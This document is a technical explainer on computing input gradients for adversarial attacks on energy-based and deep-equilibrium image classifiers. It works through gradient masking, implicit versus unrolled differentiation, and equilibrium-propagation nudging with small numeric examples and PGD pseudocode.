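# Gradient-based attacks on energy-based image classifiers and the question of masked gradients

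## Energy-based classifiers, equilibrium outputs and gradient attacks

An image classifier assigns a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. Most current ones are feedforward neural networks, which pass the pixel values once through a fixed stack of layers to produce one score per class. A smaller family of networks has feedback connections or applies the same layer repeatedly, so its internal state keeps changing while the image stays the same. After enough iterations the state settles, and a readout converts it into a label. Many of these networks are called energy-based because their state changes in a way that reduces a scalar quantity called the energy.

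Interest in such networks comes partly from neuroscience and partly from analog hardware, where the circuit would physically settle to equilibrium. Some of these networks also appear unusually hard to fool with adversarial images, but whether they are depends on how the attack generates those images.

### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

Changing the pixels of a correctly classified photo can change its label, even when the change is too faint for a person to notice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original and that the classifier gets wrong. Closeness is commonly measured by the l-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or by the l2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The distance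 must stay within a limit ε, because otherwise the attacker could replace the photo with a picture of something else. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common l-infinity limit is 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

An evaluation must also specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of any defence. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker knows its distribution but not the particular draws. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the predictions. Square Attack is a black-box attack that makes random square-shaped changes to the image and uses no gradients. AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, combines Square Attack with gradient-based attacks.

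The usual white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs. The attacker computes the input gradient, meaning the derivative of the classification loss with respect to every pixel, takes a step that raises the loss, and repeats:

x(i+1) = Π[ x(i) + α · g(i) ]

Here α is the step size and g(i) is the direction of steepest ascent. Under an l-infinity limit, g(i) is the sign of the gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by α. Under an l2 limit, it is the gradient rescaled to length one. The projection Π replaces any image outside the limit with the nearest allowed one. Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) ran 20 such steps with α = ε/8 in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?* At ε = 8/255, each step is one brightness level. A pixel that starts at level 100 and has a positive gradient at every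 step reaches 108 after eight steps, and the projection holds it there for the remaining twelve.

Both versions discard the length of the gradient and keep its direction. PGD therefore still works when the gradient is small, but not when it is zero or points in a direction that doesn't help the attack. Ordinary backpropagation supplies the gradient in a feedforward network, but in a settling network the attacker first has to decide how to differentiate through the settling.

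### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

When PGD fails, either no adversarial example exists within ε, or one exists and the gradient did not lead to it. The second case is called gradient masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term for defences that leave a model without "useful gradients". The paper's example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. Its output is constant except for jumps at the boundaries, so an attack has no slope to follow, but adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of it often fool it.

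Their own attack does not use the target's gradients. They train a substitute network on the labels that the target returns, attack the substitute, and then try the resulting images on the target. One target was a network that they had hardened by training it on adversarial examples of size 0.15. Against attacks of size 0.3, images made from the target's own gradients fooled it 10.12% of the time, while images made from the substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time. The network was still vulnerable, but its gradients were a poor guide to finding images that fooled it. When they hardened the network at size 0.3 instead, both figures fell to about 1%, so that defence also held up against the substitute attack. Gradient-free attacks are a useful cross-check because masking does not affect them, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out.

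Masking can be unintentional. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), a critique of a robustness score named CLEVER, counts a gradient as masked if it is too small, too noisy or points in the wrong direction, whether or not the designer knew. This matters for settling networks because their designers were mostly thinking about brains or hardware, not hiding gradients.

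Obfuscated gradients are a narrower category. Athalye and colleagues reserve the term for masking that follows from how someone built the defence, as opposed to masking that a network picks up in training. They describe three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of non-differentiable operations or numerical instability.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run, because the defence randomises the network or its input.
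- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence evaluates a network many times over and feeds each output into the next evaluation. Unrolled, such a loop is an extremely deep network.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reports that seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defences it examined relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The third kind of obfuscation it describes is vanishing or exploding gradients, which often arise when a defence repeatedly feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next. This description fits a settling network almost exactly. That is a reason to suspect that such a network masks its gradients, though an iterated computation does not necessarily lose its gradient.

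### Energy, attractors and basins

*Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) describes the general approach, in which a system's state x changes so that a scalar energy function E(x) never increases. The textbook case is dx/dt = −∇E(x), for which dE/dt = −‖∇E‖². The energy falls until the gradient is zero, and the state then stays at that point, which is called an equilibrium. A strict local minimum of E is an attractor, an equilibrium to which nearby states return, and the set of starting states that end up there is its basin of attraction. In a classifier, the energy also depends on the weights and the image. Learning slowly changes the weights, and therefore the energy function, while classification quickly lowers the energy by changing the state with the weights and image held fixed.

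One state variable s is enough for a picture. Let

E(s) = (s² − 1)²/4 − b·s

and set b = 0. The landscape has two valleys, one at s = −1 (call it "cat") and one at s = +1 ("dog"), with a ridge at 0. Every start to the right of the ridge ends at +1, and every start to the left ends at −1.

The image can either set only the starting state or serve as a clamped input, fed in at every iteration. In the first case, if the image puts the state at 0.3 and an attacker shifts it to 0.2, both starts roll to +1, so the change does not affect the final state. In the second case, the image acts through b, which tilts the landscape. Raising b from 0 to 0.1 moves the right-hand valley floor from 1 to about 1.05 and the ridge from 0 to about −0.10, so a state that starts at −0.05 now rolls right instead of left. Past b ≈ 0.385, the left valley disappears and every start ends on the right. Perturbing a clamped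 input therefore generally shifts the equilibrium, and near a ridge it can send the state to a different equilibrium.

Absorption of the first sort does happen in larger networks. *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) tests it on a Hopfield-type network that stores many patterns. The state starts at an overlap of 0.6 with a stored pattern, where 1 would be a perfect match. In each of ten rounds, an adversary flips a fixed share of the currently correct neurons, and the network then gets one sweep of updates to repair the damage. A strong adversary picks the neurons that the network is least able to recover. The paper measures the threshold share of flips up to which the memory survives, which the theory for infinitely large networks overestimated. The adversary doesn't use a loss gradient to choose neurons, so gradient masking cannot explain survival below the threshold.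 However, this adversary changes neurons directly, while an attacker on an image classifier can change only pixels.

### Equilibrium propagation and the EP-CNN

*Equilibrium Propagation* (Scellier and Bengio, 2016) introduced a way to train such networks without a separate backpropagation pass. The network has a Hopfield-type energy with symmetric weights, so the connection from unit i to unit j has the same strength as the connection from j to i. In the free phase, the input units are clamped to the image and the other units change to lower the energy until they settle, at which point the output units hold the prediction. The nudged phase adds a small multiple β of the output error to the energy. This pulls the outputs slightly towards the correct label, and the effect spreads back through the hidden layers until the network settles at a new equilibrium close to the first. Each weight then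 changes in proportion to the difference between the two equilibria in the product of its two units' activities, divided by β. As β goes to zero, this update becomes gradient descent on the prediction error. The nudged phase is used only in training, so an attack at test time targets the free phase.

The estimate is biased when β is of practical size, and for some years this bias limited the method to small networks and handwritten digits. In *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets*, Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2021) removed the main part of the bias by nudging twice, once with +β and once with −β. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes, the old estimate gave a test error of 86.64%, hardly better than guessing. The symmetric estimate, used with a separate softmax readout that turns the final state into class probabilities, reduced the error to 11.68%.

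Mansingh and colleagues built their attacked network on this work and named it the EP-CNN. Its energy function is

Φ(x, s) = Σ sⁿ⁺¹ · P(wₙ₊₁ ⋆ sⁿ) + Σ sⁿ⁺¹ · wₙ₊₁ sⁿ

where sⁿ is the state of layer n, s⁰ is the image x, w are the weights, ⋆ is convolution and P is pooling, which shrinks a feature map by summarising neighbouring values. The first sum runs over convolutional layers and the second over fully connected ones. Each term couples a layer to the next, so its derivative pulls on both, and that is where the feedback comes from. The state updates by

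s(t+1) = ∂Φ/∂s, evaluated at s(t)

and has reached equilibrium when s* = ∂Φ/∂s*. Implementations also pass the right-hand side through an activation function that keeps the values bounded.

Φ is an energy in a slightly loose sense. If we ignore the activation function, the equilibria are the stationary points of ½‖s‖² − Φ, because setting its derivative to zero gives s = ∂Φ/∂s. Each update is then a gradient-descent step on this function with step size one. A step that large may overshoot, so the formula alone does not guarantee that the network settles.

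In practice, people run the network for a set number of steps. In the four-layer EP-CNN, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images stays at chance (10%) for the first three steps because the signal from the image has not yet reached the last layer, then climbs and levels off. *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (E P and Srinivasan, 2025) extended the method to 13 layers and reached 93.92% clean accuracy with 120 free-phase steps, without waiting for a true equilibrium. The "equilibrium output" of such a network can therefore still be changing slightly.

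### Deep equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model, or DEQ, keeps the resting state and drops the requirement of an energy. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, started from the observation that when a network repeats one layer many times, its hidden values tend to converge. They skipped the repetition and solved for the limit directly:

z* = f(z*; x)

Here f is the layer, x the clamped input and z* the output state. A numerical root-finder such as Broyden's method starts from z = 0 and reduces the residual f(z; x) − z until it falls below a tolerance or the iterations run out. The layer f can be almost any stable function, and it doesn't need symmetric weights or an energy function to minimise.

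The attractor picture only partly applies here. If f is contractive, meaning that it brings any two states closer together, then iteration from any starting state reaches the same z*, as *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes. Such a model has one attractor per image and no ridges. The starting state doesn't affect where the model settles, but disturbed pixels still can, because they move z* itself. Hopfield networks can behave the same way. Montanari and colleagues cite a condition on the weights under which each constant input has exactly one equilibrium, reached from every starting state.

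### The other meaning of "energy-based classifier"

The term "energy-based" also covers classifiers that do not settle to an equilibrium. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) reinterpreted a standard classifier's class scores, the logits, as energies that define a probability for each pair of image and label. They called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. In the notation of *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024), the joint energy E(x, y) is minus the logit of class y, and the marginal energy E(x) is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all logits. The usual cross-entropy loss is then E(x, y) − E(x). If the logits are 5, 2 and 1 and the first class is correct, E(x, y) is −5, E(x) is about −5.07, and the loss is about 0.07.

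In this reading, untargeted PGD raises the loss, so it pushes the joint energy up and the marginal energy down. Mirza and colleagues found that the resulting images have lower marginal energy than natural ones, which makes them more typical by the model's measure. But the energy is computed from the output of a single forward pass, and an attacker can backpropagate through that pass as through any other. The attacker faces an iterative output only if someone adds a loop, such as one that cleans the image by lowering its energy before classification.

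### Absorbed perturbation or hidden gradient

When a network does settle, a failed attack may mean either that settling made the network robust or that it deprived the attack of a useful gradient. Mansingh and colleagues say that the settling dynamics involve a process that "gets rid of small input perturbations", but they also concede that convergence to an equilibrium "may cause the gradient to vanish".

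Mansingh and colleagues base their theoretical case for real robustness on basins, arguing that the chance of a perturbation of size ε leading to a different equilibrium scales as ε^α, where α is the uncertainty exponent. The printed formula gives this as the chance of reaching the same equilibrium, but that would make agreement rarer as perturbations shrink, so they must mean a different equilibrium. With α = 1, making a perturbation ten times smaller makes it ten times less likely to change the outcome. The reduction is only about 20% when α = 0.1, where the basins interleave finely. They hypothesise that feedback and local learning raise the exponent, but leave measuring it to future work.

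The two-valley picture shows how both readings can hold for one model. In this example, the image sets the starting state at 0.3, with b = 0. If the attacker can move the start by at most 0.1, no allowed change crosses the ridge, so the model is robust. If the limit is 0.4, the attacker can reach −0.1 and flip the label, so an adversarial example exists. After ten units of time, though, the slope of the final state with respect to the start is about 0.00000008. PGD uses only the sign of this slope, so in exact arithmetic it would still move the start left across the ridge. In a large network, rounding and solver error can easily exceed a slope that small, and the attack then fails at 0.4 as well as at 0.1. EP-CNNs and DEQs keep the image clamped, so their equilibria move with the pixels, and their gradients need not shrink nearly as much.

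## How an attacker computes the gradient of an equilibrium

PGD needs the input gradient at every step. In a settling network the loss depends on the image through the equilibrium, so the attacker has to work out how the equilibrium moves when the pixels change. Let f(s, x) stand for one update of the state s with the image x clamped. In a DEQ, f is the repeated layer. In an EP-CNN, it is ∂Φ/∂s followed by the activation function. The network settles at s* = f(s*, x), and the readout and loss function turn s* into a number L = ℓ(s*, y), where y is the true label. By the chain rule,

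∇ₓL = (ds*/dx)ᵀ g, with g = ∂ℓ/∂s at s*

Backpropagation through the readout supplies g. The hard part is ds*/dx, a matrix with one row per unit and one column per pixel.

A network with a single unit and a single pixel is small enough to check by hand:

s = tanh(0.5s + x), with x = 0.5

Starting from s = 0, the state moves to 0.462, 0.624, 0.671 and so on, and settles at about 0.688. The slope of tanh there is 1 − 0.688² ≈ 0.527, so one update multiplies a small change in x by 0.527 and a small change in s by half that, 0.263. The exact derivative of the equilibrium with respect to x is about 0.715. It is larger than 0.527 because each change in s feeds into the next update.

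### Unrolling the iterations

The most direct method treats T settling iterations as a feedforward network of T layers that share their weights. The attacker runs the iterations, keeps every intermediate state, and lets automatic differentiation work backwards from the loss to the pixels. Let Jₓ = ∂f/∂x and Jₛ = ∂f/∂s be the Jacobians, the matrices of partial derivatives of one update. If the starting state doesn't depend on the image, the derivative of the state builds up as

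dsₜ₊₁/dx = Jₓ + Jₛ · dsₜ/dx, starting from zero

with both Jacobians taken at sₜ. In the example this gives 0.786, 0.851, 0.784, 0.742 and 0.725 for the first five states, and then approaches 0.715. The early values are too high because tanh is steeper near zero, where the state starts.

Each of these numbers is the exact derivative of the state at that iteration, up to rounding. This exactness is the main advantage of unrolling, because a deployed classifier that stops after T iterations predicts from s_T, and unrolling differentiates s_T whether or not it is an equilibrium.

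The memory required grows in proportion to the number of iterations, as *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* points out. The deepest EP-trained network described so far uses 120 free-phase steps, so the attacker would have to keep 120 copies of every layer's state. Checkpointing reduces the memory needed by storing only some of these copies and recomputing the rest. *TorchDEQ* (2023), a software library for deep equilibrium models, offers checkpointing, which makes training take about 1.5 times as long.

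A DEQ's solver is usually Broyden's method or Anderson acceleration, which combine information from several past states, so unrolling the deployed computation means differentiating through those operations as well. The attacker can substitute plain iteration if it converges to the same equilibrium. Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models*, stress that many solver paths can lead to one equilibrium. The substitution is harmless at convergence, but if the defender's solver stops early, the attacker is differentiating a different classifier from the one deployed.

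McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025), in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, found a way to differentiate the finite computation exactly without storing it. Their solver carries two copies of the state, a and b, and updates them in turn:

a ← (1 − r)a + r·f(b, x)

b ← (1 − r)b + r·f(a, x)

Because the second line uses the new a, the program can run the steps backwards from the final pair. It first recovers the old b as (b − r·f(a, x))/(1 − r), then the old a in the same way. With r = 0.5, the first step of the scalar example takes the pair from (0, 0) to (0.231, 0.274), and the backward step returns it to (0, 0). The program rebuilds each state when the backward pass needs it, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

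Dividing by 1 − r amplifies rounding error, tenfold per step at r = 0.9. McCallum and colleagues therefore do the additions and subtractions in 64-bit arithmetic and recommend r between 0.5 and 0.9. Their best CIFAR-10 model reaches 94.4% clean accuracy with only eight evaluations of f, after which the state may still be some distance from equilibrium. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) state in *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models* that reversible gradients are those of the finite iteration, not of the exact equilibrium. An attacker needs the gradient of the finite iteration, because the model uses that iteration to classify the image. But the method works only on a model whose solver has this reversible form, so it doesn't recover the path of a Broyden solver.

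### Implicit differentiation

The alternative is to forget the path and use the equation that the equilibrium satisfies. Since s* = f(s*, x) holds for every image near x, both sides must change by the same amount when x changes:

ds*/dx = Jₛ · ds*/dx + Jₓ

(I − Jₛ) · ds*/dx = Jₓ

ds*/dx = (I − Jₛ)⁻¹ Jₓ

Here I is the identity matrix and both Jacobians are taken at s*. The scalar example gives 0.527/(1 − 0.263) = 0.715.

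Nobody computes the inverse for a real network. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Implicit Models*, note that the Jacobian can exceed a million rows and a million columns. Substituting the formula into the chain rule removes the need for it:

∇ₓL = Jₓᵀ u, where (I − Jₛ)ᵀ u = g

The vector u, called the adjoint, has only as many entries as the state. *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* (Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to adversarial examples and finds u by repeating u ← Jₛᵀu + g. Each repetition takes one vector-Jacobian product, which automatic differentiation computes without forming Jₛ. With g = 1 in the example, u goes 1, 1.263, 1.333 and settles at 1.358, and multiplying by 0.527 gives 0.715 again.

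The attacker computes the gradient from the image, the settled state and the gradient of the loss at that state, so memory doesn't grow with the number of settling iterations. The computation can still take time. Geng and colleagues report that DEQ training commonly spent more than 30 Broyden iterations on the backward solve alone. Mathematically, f must be continuously differentiable and I − Jₛ must be nonsingular (*DEFlow*, 2026). The solver must also have found the equilibrium.

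When all of these conditions hold, the implicit gradient agrees with the unrolled one. Geng and colleagues tested this on a one-layer model in which each update shrank distances by at least 10%. They ran 100 iterations, which brought the relative residual below 0.00001. The cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when their directions are identical, stayed above 0.9999.

### Why convergence matters

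The derivation started from s* = f(s*, x). If the solver stops while the residual is still appreciable, that equation is false at the state where it stopped, and differentiating it gives the derivative of neither that state nor the equilibrium. The scalar example shows the size of the error:

| Updates | State | Unrolled derivative of that state | Implicit formula at that state |
|---|---|---|---|
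| 1 | 0.462 | 0.786 | 0.880 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.851 | 0.759 |
| 3 | 0.671 | 0.784 | 0.727 |
| 5 | 0.687 | 0.725 | 0.716 |
| 8 | 0.688 | 0.715 | 0.715 |

A classifier that stops after two updates has a derivative of 0.851, but the implicit formula gives 0.759. The values in the implicit column approach the equilibrium derivative, 0.715, in fewer updates, so the formula would give the better estimate if the deployed model settled fully.

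Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, warn that a general DEQ is not guaranteed to converge, and that it is unclear whether a solver that converges on clean images still does so on perturbed ones. This matters for PGD because it changes the image at every step. An iteration limit that was ample at step 1 may be too low at step 15, and an attacker who checks the residual only on the clean image will not notice. The backward solve has its own residual, which needs the same check. Yang and colleagues also note that the implicit gradient skips every intermediate state, and their own attacks exploit this by targeting those states.

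The formula becomes ill-conditioned when I − Jₛ is nearly singular, meaning that this matrix shrinks some direction of the state almost to zero. In the scalar network, replacing the feedback weight 0.5 with w and setting x = 0 gives an equilibrium of 0, where tanh has slope 1 and the derivative is 1/(1 − w). The derivative is 2 for w = 0.5 and 100 for w = 0.99. At w = 0.99, an error of 0.005 in Jₛ changes the derivative to 67 or 200, depending on the error's sign. The backward iteration also slows down as w approaches 1. It needs 7 terms to come within 1% of the right answer when w = 0.5, and 459 when w = 0.99.

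*Response Renormalization for Critical Deep Equilibrium Models* (Silva, 2026) analyzes the case of many units. The singular values σ of I − Jₛ measure how strongly it stretches or shrinks different directions. The backward solve multiplies the part of g along each direction by 1/σ, so a direction with a very small σ can dominate the gradient if the loss is sensitive to it. This amplification can be much larger than the eigenvalues of Jₛ suggest. In Silva's two-unit example, both eigenvalues are 1 − ε and one unit drives the other with strength M, so the inverse contains a term M/ε². With ε = 0.1 and M = 1, that term is 100, while the eigenvalues alone would suggest 10.

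A long gradient doesn't affect PGD, which discards the length. A backward solver that stops early can mislead it, however, because the solver underestimates the nearly singular direction most, and other directions then determine the signs of the pixel steps. Defenders can reduce this problem during training with Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the size of Jₛ and, according to *DEFlow*, helps the backward solve converge. Silva's remedy raises the smallest singular values to a floor in the backward pass and leaves the rest unchanged. Raising a σ of 0.001 to 0.1, for instance, cuts the gain from 1,000 to 10. Silva designed this for training, tested it on physical simulations, and acknowledges that it biases the gradient along the lifted directions. This bias makes the remedy a poor choice for an attacker, who wants to find the directions with a tiny σ because those are the ones in which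 a small push moves the equilibrium a long way.

### Truncated and phantom gradients

Many DEQ programs don't solve the adjoint system at all. If Jₛ shrinks under repeated multiplication, the inverse equals an infinite sum, the Neumann series:

(I − Jₛ)⁻¹ = I + Jₛ + Jₛ² + Jₛ³ + …

Keeping only the first few terms approximates the gradient with less computation. In the example, one term gives 0.527, two give 0.666 and three give 0.702, against the exact 0.715. The relative shortfall with m terms is 0.263ᵐ, or about 26%, 7% and 2% for these three estimates. The one-term version, known as Jacobian-free backpropagation, omits the inverse.

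Phantom gradients, which Geng and colleagues introduced, unroll k damped steps from the solver's final state:

s ← (1 − λ)s + λ·f(s, x)

Backpropagation runs through these k steps and treats the state before them as a constant. Memory use grows with k, which is usually small. A variant that sums a damped Neumann series at the final state uses only constant memory. The two variants agree at an exact equilibrium. The scalar example gives 0.643 with k = 5 and λ = 0.5, a setting Geng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. This is a worse estimate than the 0.714 from five undamped terms.

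Damping helps when the feedback is strongly negative. If Jₛ = −1.2, the undamped series 1 − 1.2 + 1.44 − … diverges, but with λ = 0.5 each damped step multiplies the remaining error by −0.1, and the sum converges to the correct value, 1/2.2. Plain iteration would not have converged to such an equilibrium, though Broyden's method might have found it.

Phantom gradients work well for training, but that doesn't show they work well for attacks. On CIFAR-10, the model of Geng and colleagues reached 95.0% accuracy with phantom gradients and 93.8% with implicit differentiation, and it trained 1.4 times as fast with phantom gradients. Training averages over many images and can tolerate, or even benefit from, noise in the gradient, but an attacker needs the right sign for each pixel of one image.

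In the one-pixel example every truncation is positive, so PGD takes the same step with all of them. With two units, a truncation can have the wrong sign. Let s₁ = x, s₂ = −0.9s₁ and L = s₁ + 2s₂. Then L = −0.8x, so the attacker should lower x. The one-term gradient includes only the direct effect of x on s₁ and equals +1, so PGD raises x instead. The second term adds −1.8, which brings the gradient to −0.8 and corrects the sign.

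Geng and colleagues prove that a phantom gradient points uphill if the approximation error is smaller than σ²ₘᵢₙ/σₘₐₓ, where σₘᵢₙ and σₘₐₓ are the smallest and largest singular values of the derivative of f with respect to the variable one is differentiating by. This guarantee usually doesn't apply to images, because an image usually has fewer entries than the hidden state. Some directions of the state then contribute nothing to the product with Jₓᵀ, so the smallest singular value, counted over all directions of the state, is zero, and no approximation error can be smaller than that. The guarantee doesn't cover the two-unit example for the same reason, since it has one pixel and two units.

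The failure is worse in a layered network. In a four-layer EP-CNN, the image enters only the first layer and the readout uses the last. Each multiplication by Jₛᵀ carries the error signal back one layer, so the first three terms of the series contribute nothing to the input gradient, and an attacker who keeps only those terms gets a gradient of zero at every pixel.

More terms don't always help. Geng and colleagues saw performance fall when they kept many terms of the Neumann variant, because the high-order terms exploded. Dandapanthula and Ramdas found a scalar linear model, with its equilibrium solved exactly, in which adding a second term stops training from reaching zero error unless damping is used. They also prove convergence for scalar models with an odd number of terms, given a suitable starting point. Parity may matter because the m-term sum equals the exact inverse multiplied by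 1 − Jₛᵐ. When Jₛ is below −1, this factor is negative for m = 2, which reverses the gradient, but positive for m = 3.

*TorchDEQ* supports both implicit differentiation and phantom gradients, and lets users treat the model's output like that of an ordinary layer. An attack program that computes the gradient without specifying a backward method therefore uses whichever one the model's builder chose for training. The attacker should set this method deliberately.

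### Nudging the output

If a network has an energy function, an attacker can also get the gradient by letting the network settle, without backpropagating through the settling process. Laborieux and colleagues use symmetric nudging to estimate the weight gradient from the difference between the +β and −β equilibria. Replacing the weights with the image in their formula gives the gradient for an attack.

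Define

F(x, s, β) = Φ(x, s) − R(s) − β·ℓ(s, y)

where R(s) is ½‖s‖² if there is no activation function. With a smooth, increasing activation function, R is the function whose derivative is the inverse of the activation. The nudged equilibrium, written s^β, is then a state at which ∂F/∂s = 0. Let V(x, β) be the value of F at that state. Because ∂F/∂s vanishes there, the movement of s^β has no first-order effect on V, and so

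∂V/∂x = ∂Φ/∂x at s^β, and ∂V/∂β = −ℓ(s^β, y)

Differentiating V by x and then β must give the same result as doing it in the other order. Hence the rate at which ∂Φ/∂x changes with β, at β = 0, is −∇ₓL. Estimating that rate from two nudges of opposite sign gives

∇ₓL ≈ [ ∂Φ/∂x(x, s^−β) − ∂Φ/∂x(x, s^+β) ] / 2β

The order of the two terms determines the sign of the result. Laborieux and colleagues subtract the −β term from the +β term, which gives the negative of the loss gradient. This suits training, where the weights should change to reduce the loss. An attacker who used the same formula to update the image would push it towards its correct label.

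For the scalar example, Φ = s²/4 + xs, so ∂Φ/∂x is s. We take ℓ = s so that the answer is comparable with the earlier ones. The nudged network then obeys s = tanh(0.5s + x − β). With β = 0.1, the equilibria for +β and −β are 0.6064 and 0.7511, and the formula gives 0.724. Comparing the +β equilibrium with the free one instead gives 0.815, and the difference between the two estimates is the bias that the second nudge removes. At β = 0.01, the symmetric estimate is 0.7153.

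In an EP-CNN, x appears only in the term that couples the image to the first layer. The attacker therefore only has to take the difference between the first-layer states of the two nudged equilibria and send it back through the pooling and the first-layer weights. The method doesn't store the path to equilibrium, so its memory use is constant, and it would also suit analog hardware that the attacker can operate but not unroll. It requires a scalar Φ and therefore symmetric connections. Without these, swapping the order of differentiation isn't justified, so the formula doesn't apply to a general DEQ.

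The nudged phase also needs enough iterations. Laborieux and colleagues cite a theorem that, for a vanishingly small β and a converged free phase, the estimate after t nudged steps equals backpropagation truncated to t steps. In the scalar example, one, two and three nudged steps give 0.527, 0.666 and 0.702, which agrees with the theorem. If the nudged phase stops too soon in a deep network, no signal reaches the image. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) reports that the signal took five iterations to travel from the output layer to the input layer of its VGG10 model, and the experiments used ten. The same paper notes that the nudged equilibrium may be a saddle point of the energy rather than a minimum. The derivation still holds in that case because it uses only ∂F/∂s = 0.

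A nudge that is too strong can push the state into another basin, and the difference between the two equilibria then no longer approximates a derivative. Starting both nudged phases from the free equilibrium and keeping β small reduce this risk. *Dependence of Equilibrium Propagation Training Success on Network Architecture* (2026) mentions an estimate that averages over all steady states of a network that has several. But if the classifier always starts from the same state, only the steady state it reaches matters to the attacker.

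### Finite differences as a check

All these methods can go wrong quietly, through a bug or an unconverged solve. A finite difference doesn't depend on any of their formulas. The attacker moves the image a little way h along a direction v, lets the network settle, does the same in the opposite direction, and compares

[ L(x + hv) − L(x − hv) ] / 2h with v · ∇ₓL

With h = 0.001, the scalar example gives 0.715. Computing the full gradient this way for a CIFAR-10 image would take 6,144 settling runs, two for each of its 3,072 pixel values. Checking the gradient along a few random directions takes two runs per direction.

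The settling error must be much smaller than h. If each run stops within 0.0001 of its equilibrium and h = 0.001, the estimated slope in the scalar example can be off by 0.1. Rerunning the deployed classifier, with its own solver and iteration limit, tests the gradient of the computation actually under attack. If the unrolled gradient passes this test and the implicit one fails, incomplete convergence is the first thing to suspect.

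### The complete attack

PGD on an equilibrium classifier puts a settling run inside every step. Under an l-infinity limit ε it runs as follows:

```
inputs:  image x0, label y, limit ε, step size α, number of steps N
x ← x0 + a random change no larger than ε, clipped to valid pixels
repeat N times:
    s ← the classifier's starting state
    repeat  s ← f(s, x)                            # settle
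        until the residual is below tolerance
        or the iteration limit is reached
    record the residual
    g ← input gradient of ℓ(s, y)                  # differentiate
    x ← x + α · sign(g)                            # step
    x ← nearest valid image within ε of x0         # project
s ← state after settling on the final x            # settle again
report success if the readout of s is not y
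```

The attacker can compute g by any method, but the last settling run should use the deployed solver and starting state, because the gradient at the previous image only predicts how the model will respond to the new one.

The nested loops are slow. With 20 PGD steps, each using 30 solver iterations forward and 30 backward, one image takes about 1,200 passes through the layer or its derivative. Gurumurthy and colleagues reduce this number by updating the state, the adjoint and the image together. Each round applies one damped solver step to the state, one damped step of u ← Jₛᵀu + g to the adjoint, and one step along Jₓᵀu to the image. Their method minimises a loss, so an attacker reverses the sign of the image step and adds the projection. The method made adversarial training of DEQs about three times as fast. However, the early image steps use a state and an adjoint that have not settled,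 and Yang and colleagues add that coupling the three updates can hinder convergence.

Mansingh and colleagues use a time-indexed version for the EP-CNN. Since the network can make a prediction after any number of free-phase iterations, they differentiate the prediction at iteration t:

```
input gradient at time t:
    s ← the classifier's starting state
    repeat t times:  s ← f(s, x), keeping every state
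    backpropagate ℓ(s, y) through all t updates to x
```

In the main loop, this replaces both the settling run and the choice of gradient method. The final test still uses the full number of iterations. The attacker can repeat the attack with several values of t, which also shows whether a longer free phase makes the gradient more or less useful.

Very small values of t are useless to an attacker. For t = 1, 2 or 3, the input gradient of the four-layer EP-CNN is exactly zero because the image has not yet reached the last layer. For large t, Mansingh and colleagues argue that the gradient stops changing once the accuracy has levelled off. Their argument covers only how the loss depends on the prediction, and they concede that the other factor, how the prediction depends on the image, is hard to evaluate. That factor can take longer to converge than the prediction itself. In the scalar example,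 the state is within 3% of its final value after three updates, but its derivative is still almost 10% too high. The attacker should therefore increase t until the gradient itself stops changing, which may happen after the accuracy has levelled off.

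## When settling into an attractor weakens the gradient

Settling can make the input gradient vanish, depending on how the image enters the network. If the image sets only the starting state, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the state approaches its attractor. If the image stays clamped, the gradient approaches the value given by implicit differentiation, which need not be small. The tiny networks below are worked examples of both cases, not results from published experiments.

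### The image as a starting state

Associative memories usually take the image as a starting state. Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, describe recall in a network of 81 neurons. After training they set the external input to zero, load the new pattern into the neurons as initial values, and let the network run to the attractor whose basin contains that pattern. The pattern has no influence after the first moment. By the chain rule, the derivative of the final state with respect to the starting state is then a product of state Jacobians, one per update:

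ds(T)/ds(0) = Jₛ(s(T−1)) · … · Jₛ(s(1)) · Jₛ(s(0))

Near an attractor, repeated updates shrink small displacements, so the product falls exponentially with the number of updates. A one-unit network with two attractors is

s(t+1) = tanh(2s(t)), with s(0) = 0.1

The attractors are at about −0.9575 and +0.9575, and the ridge between them is at 0.

| Updates | State | Derivative with respect to s(0) |
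|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 3.94 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.957 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.9575 | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
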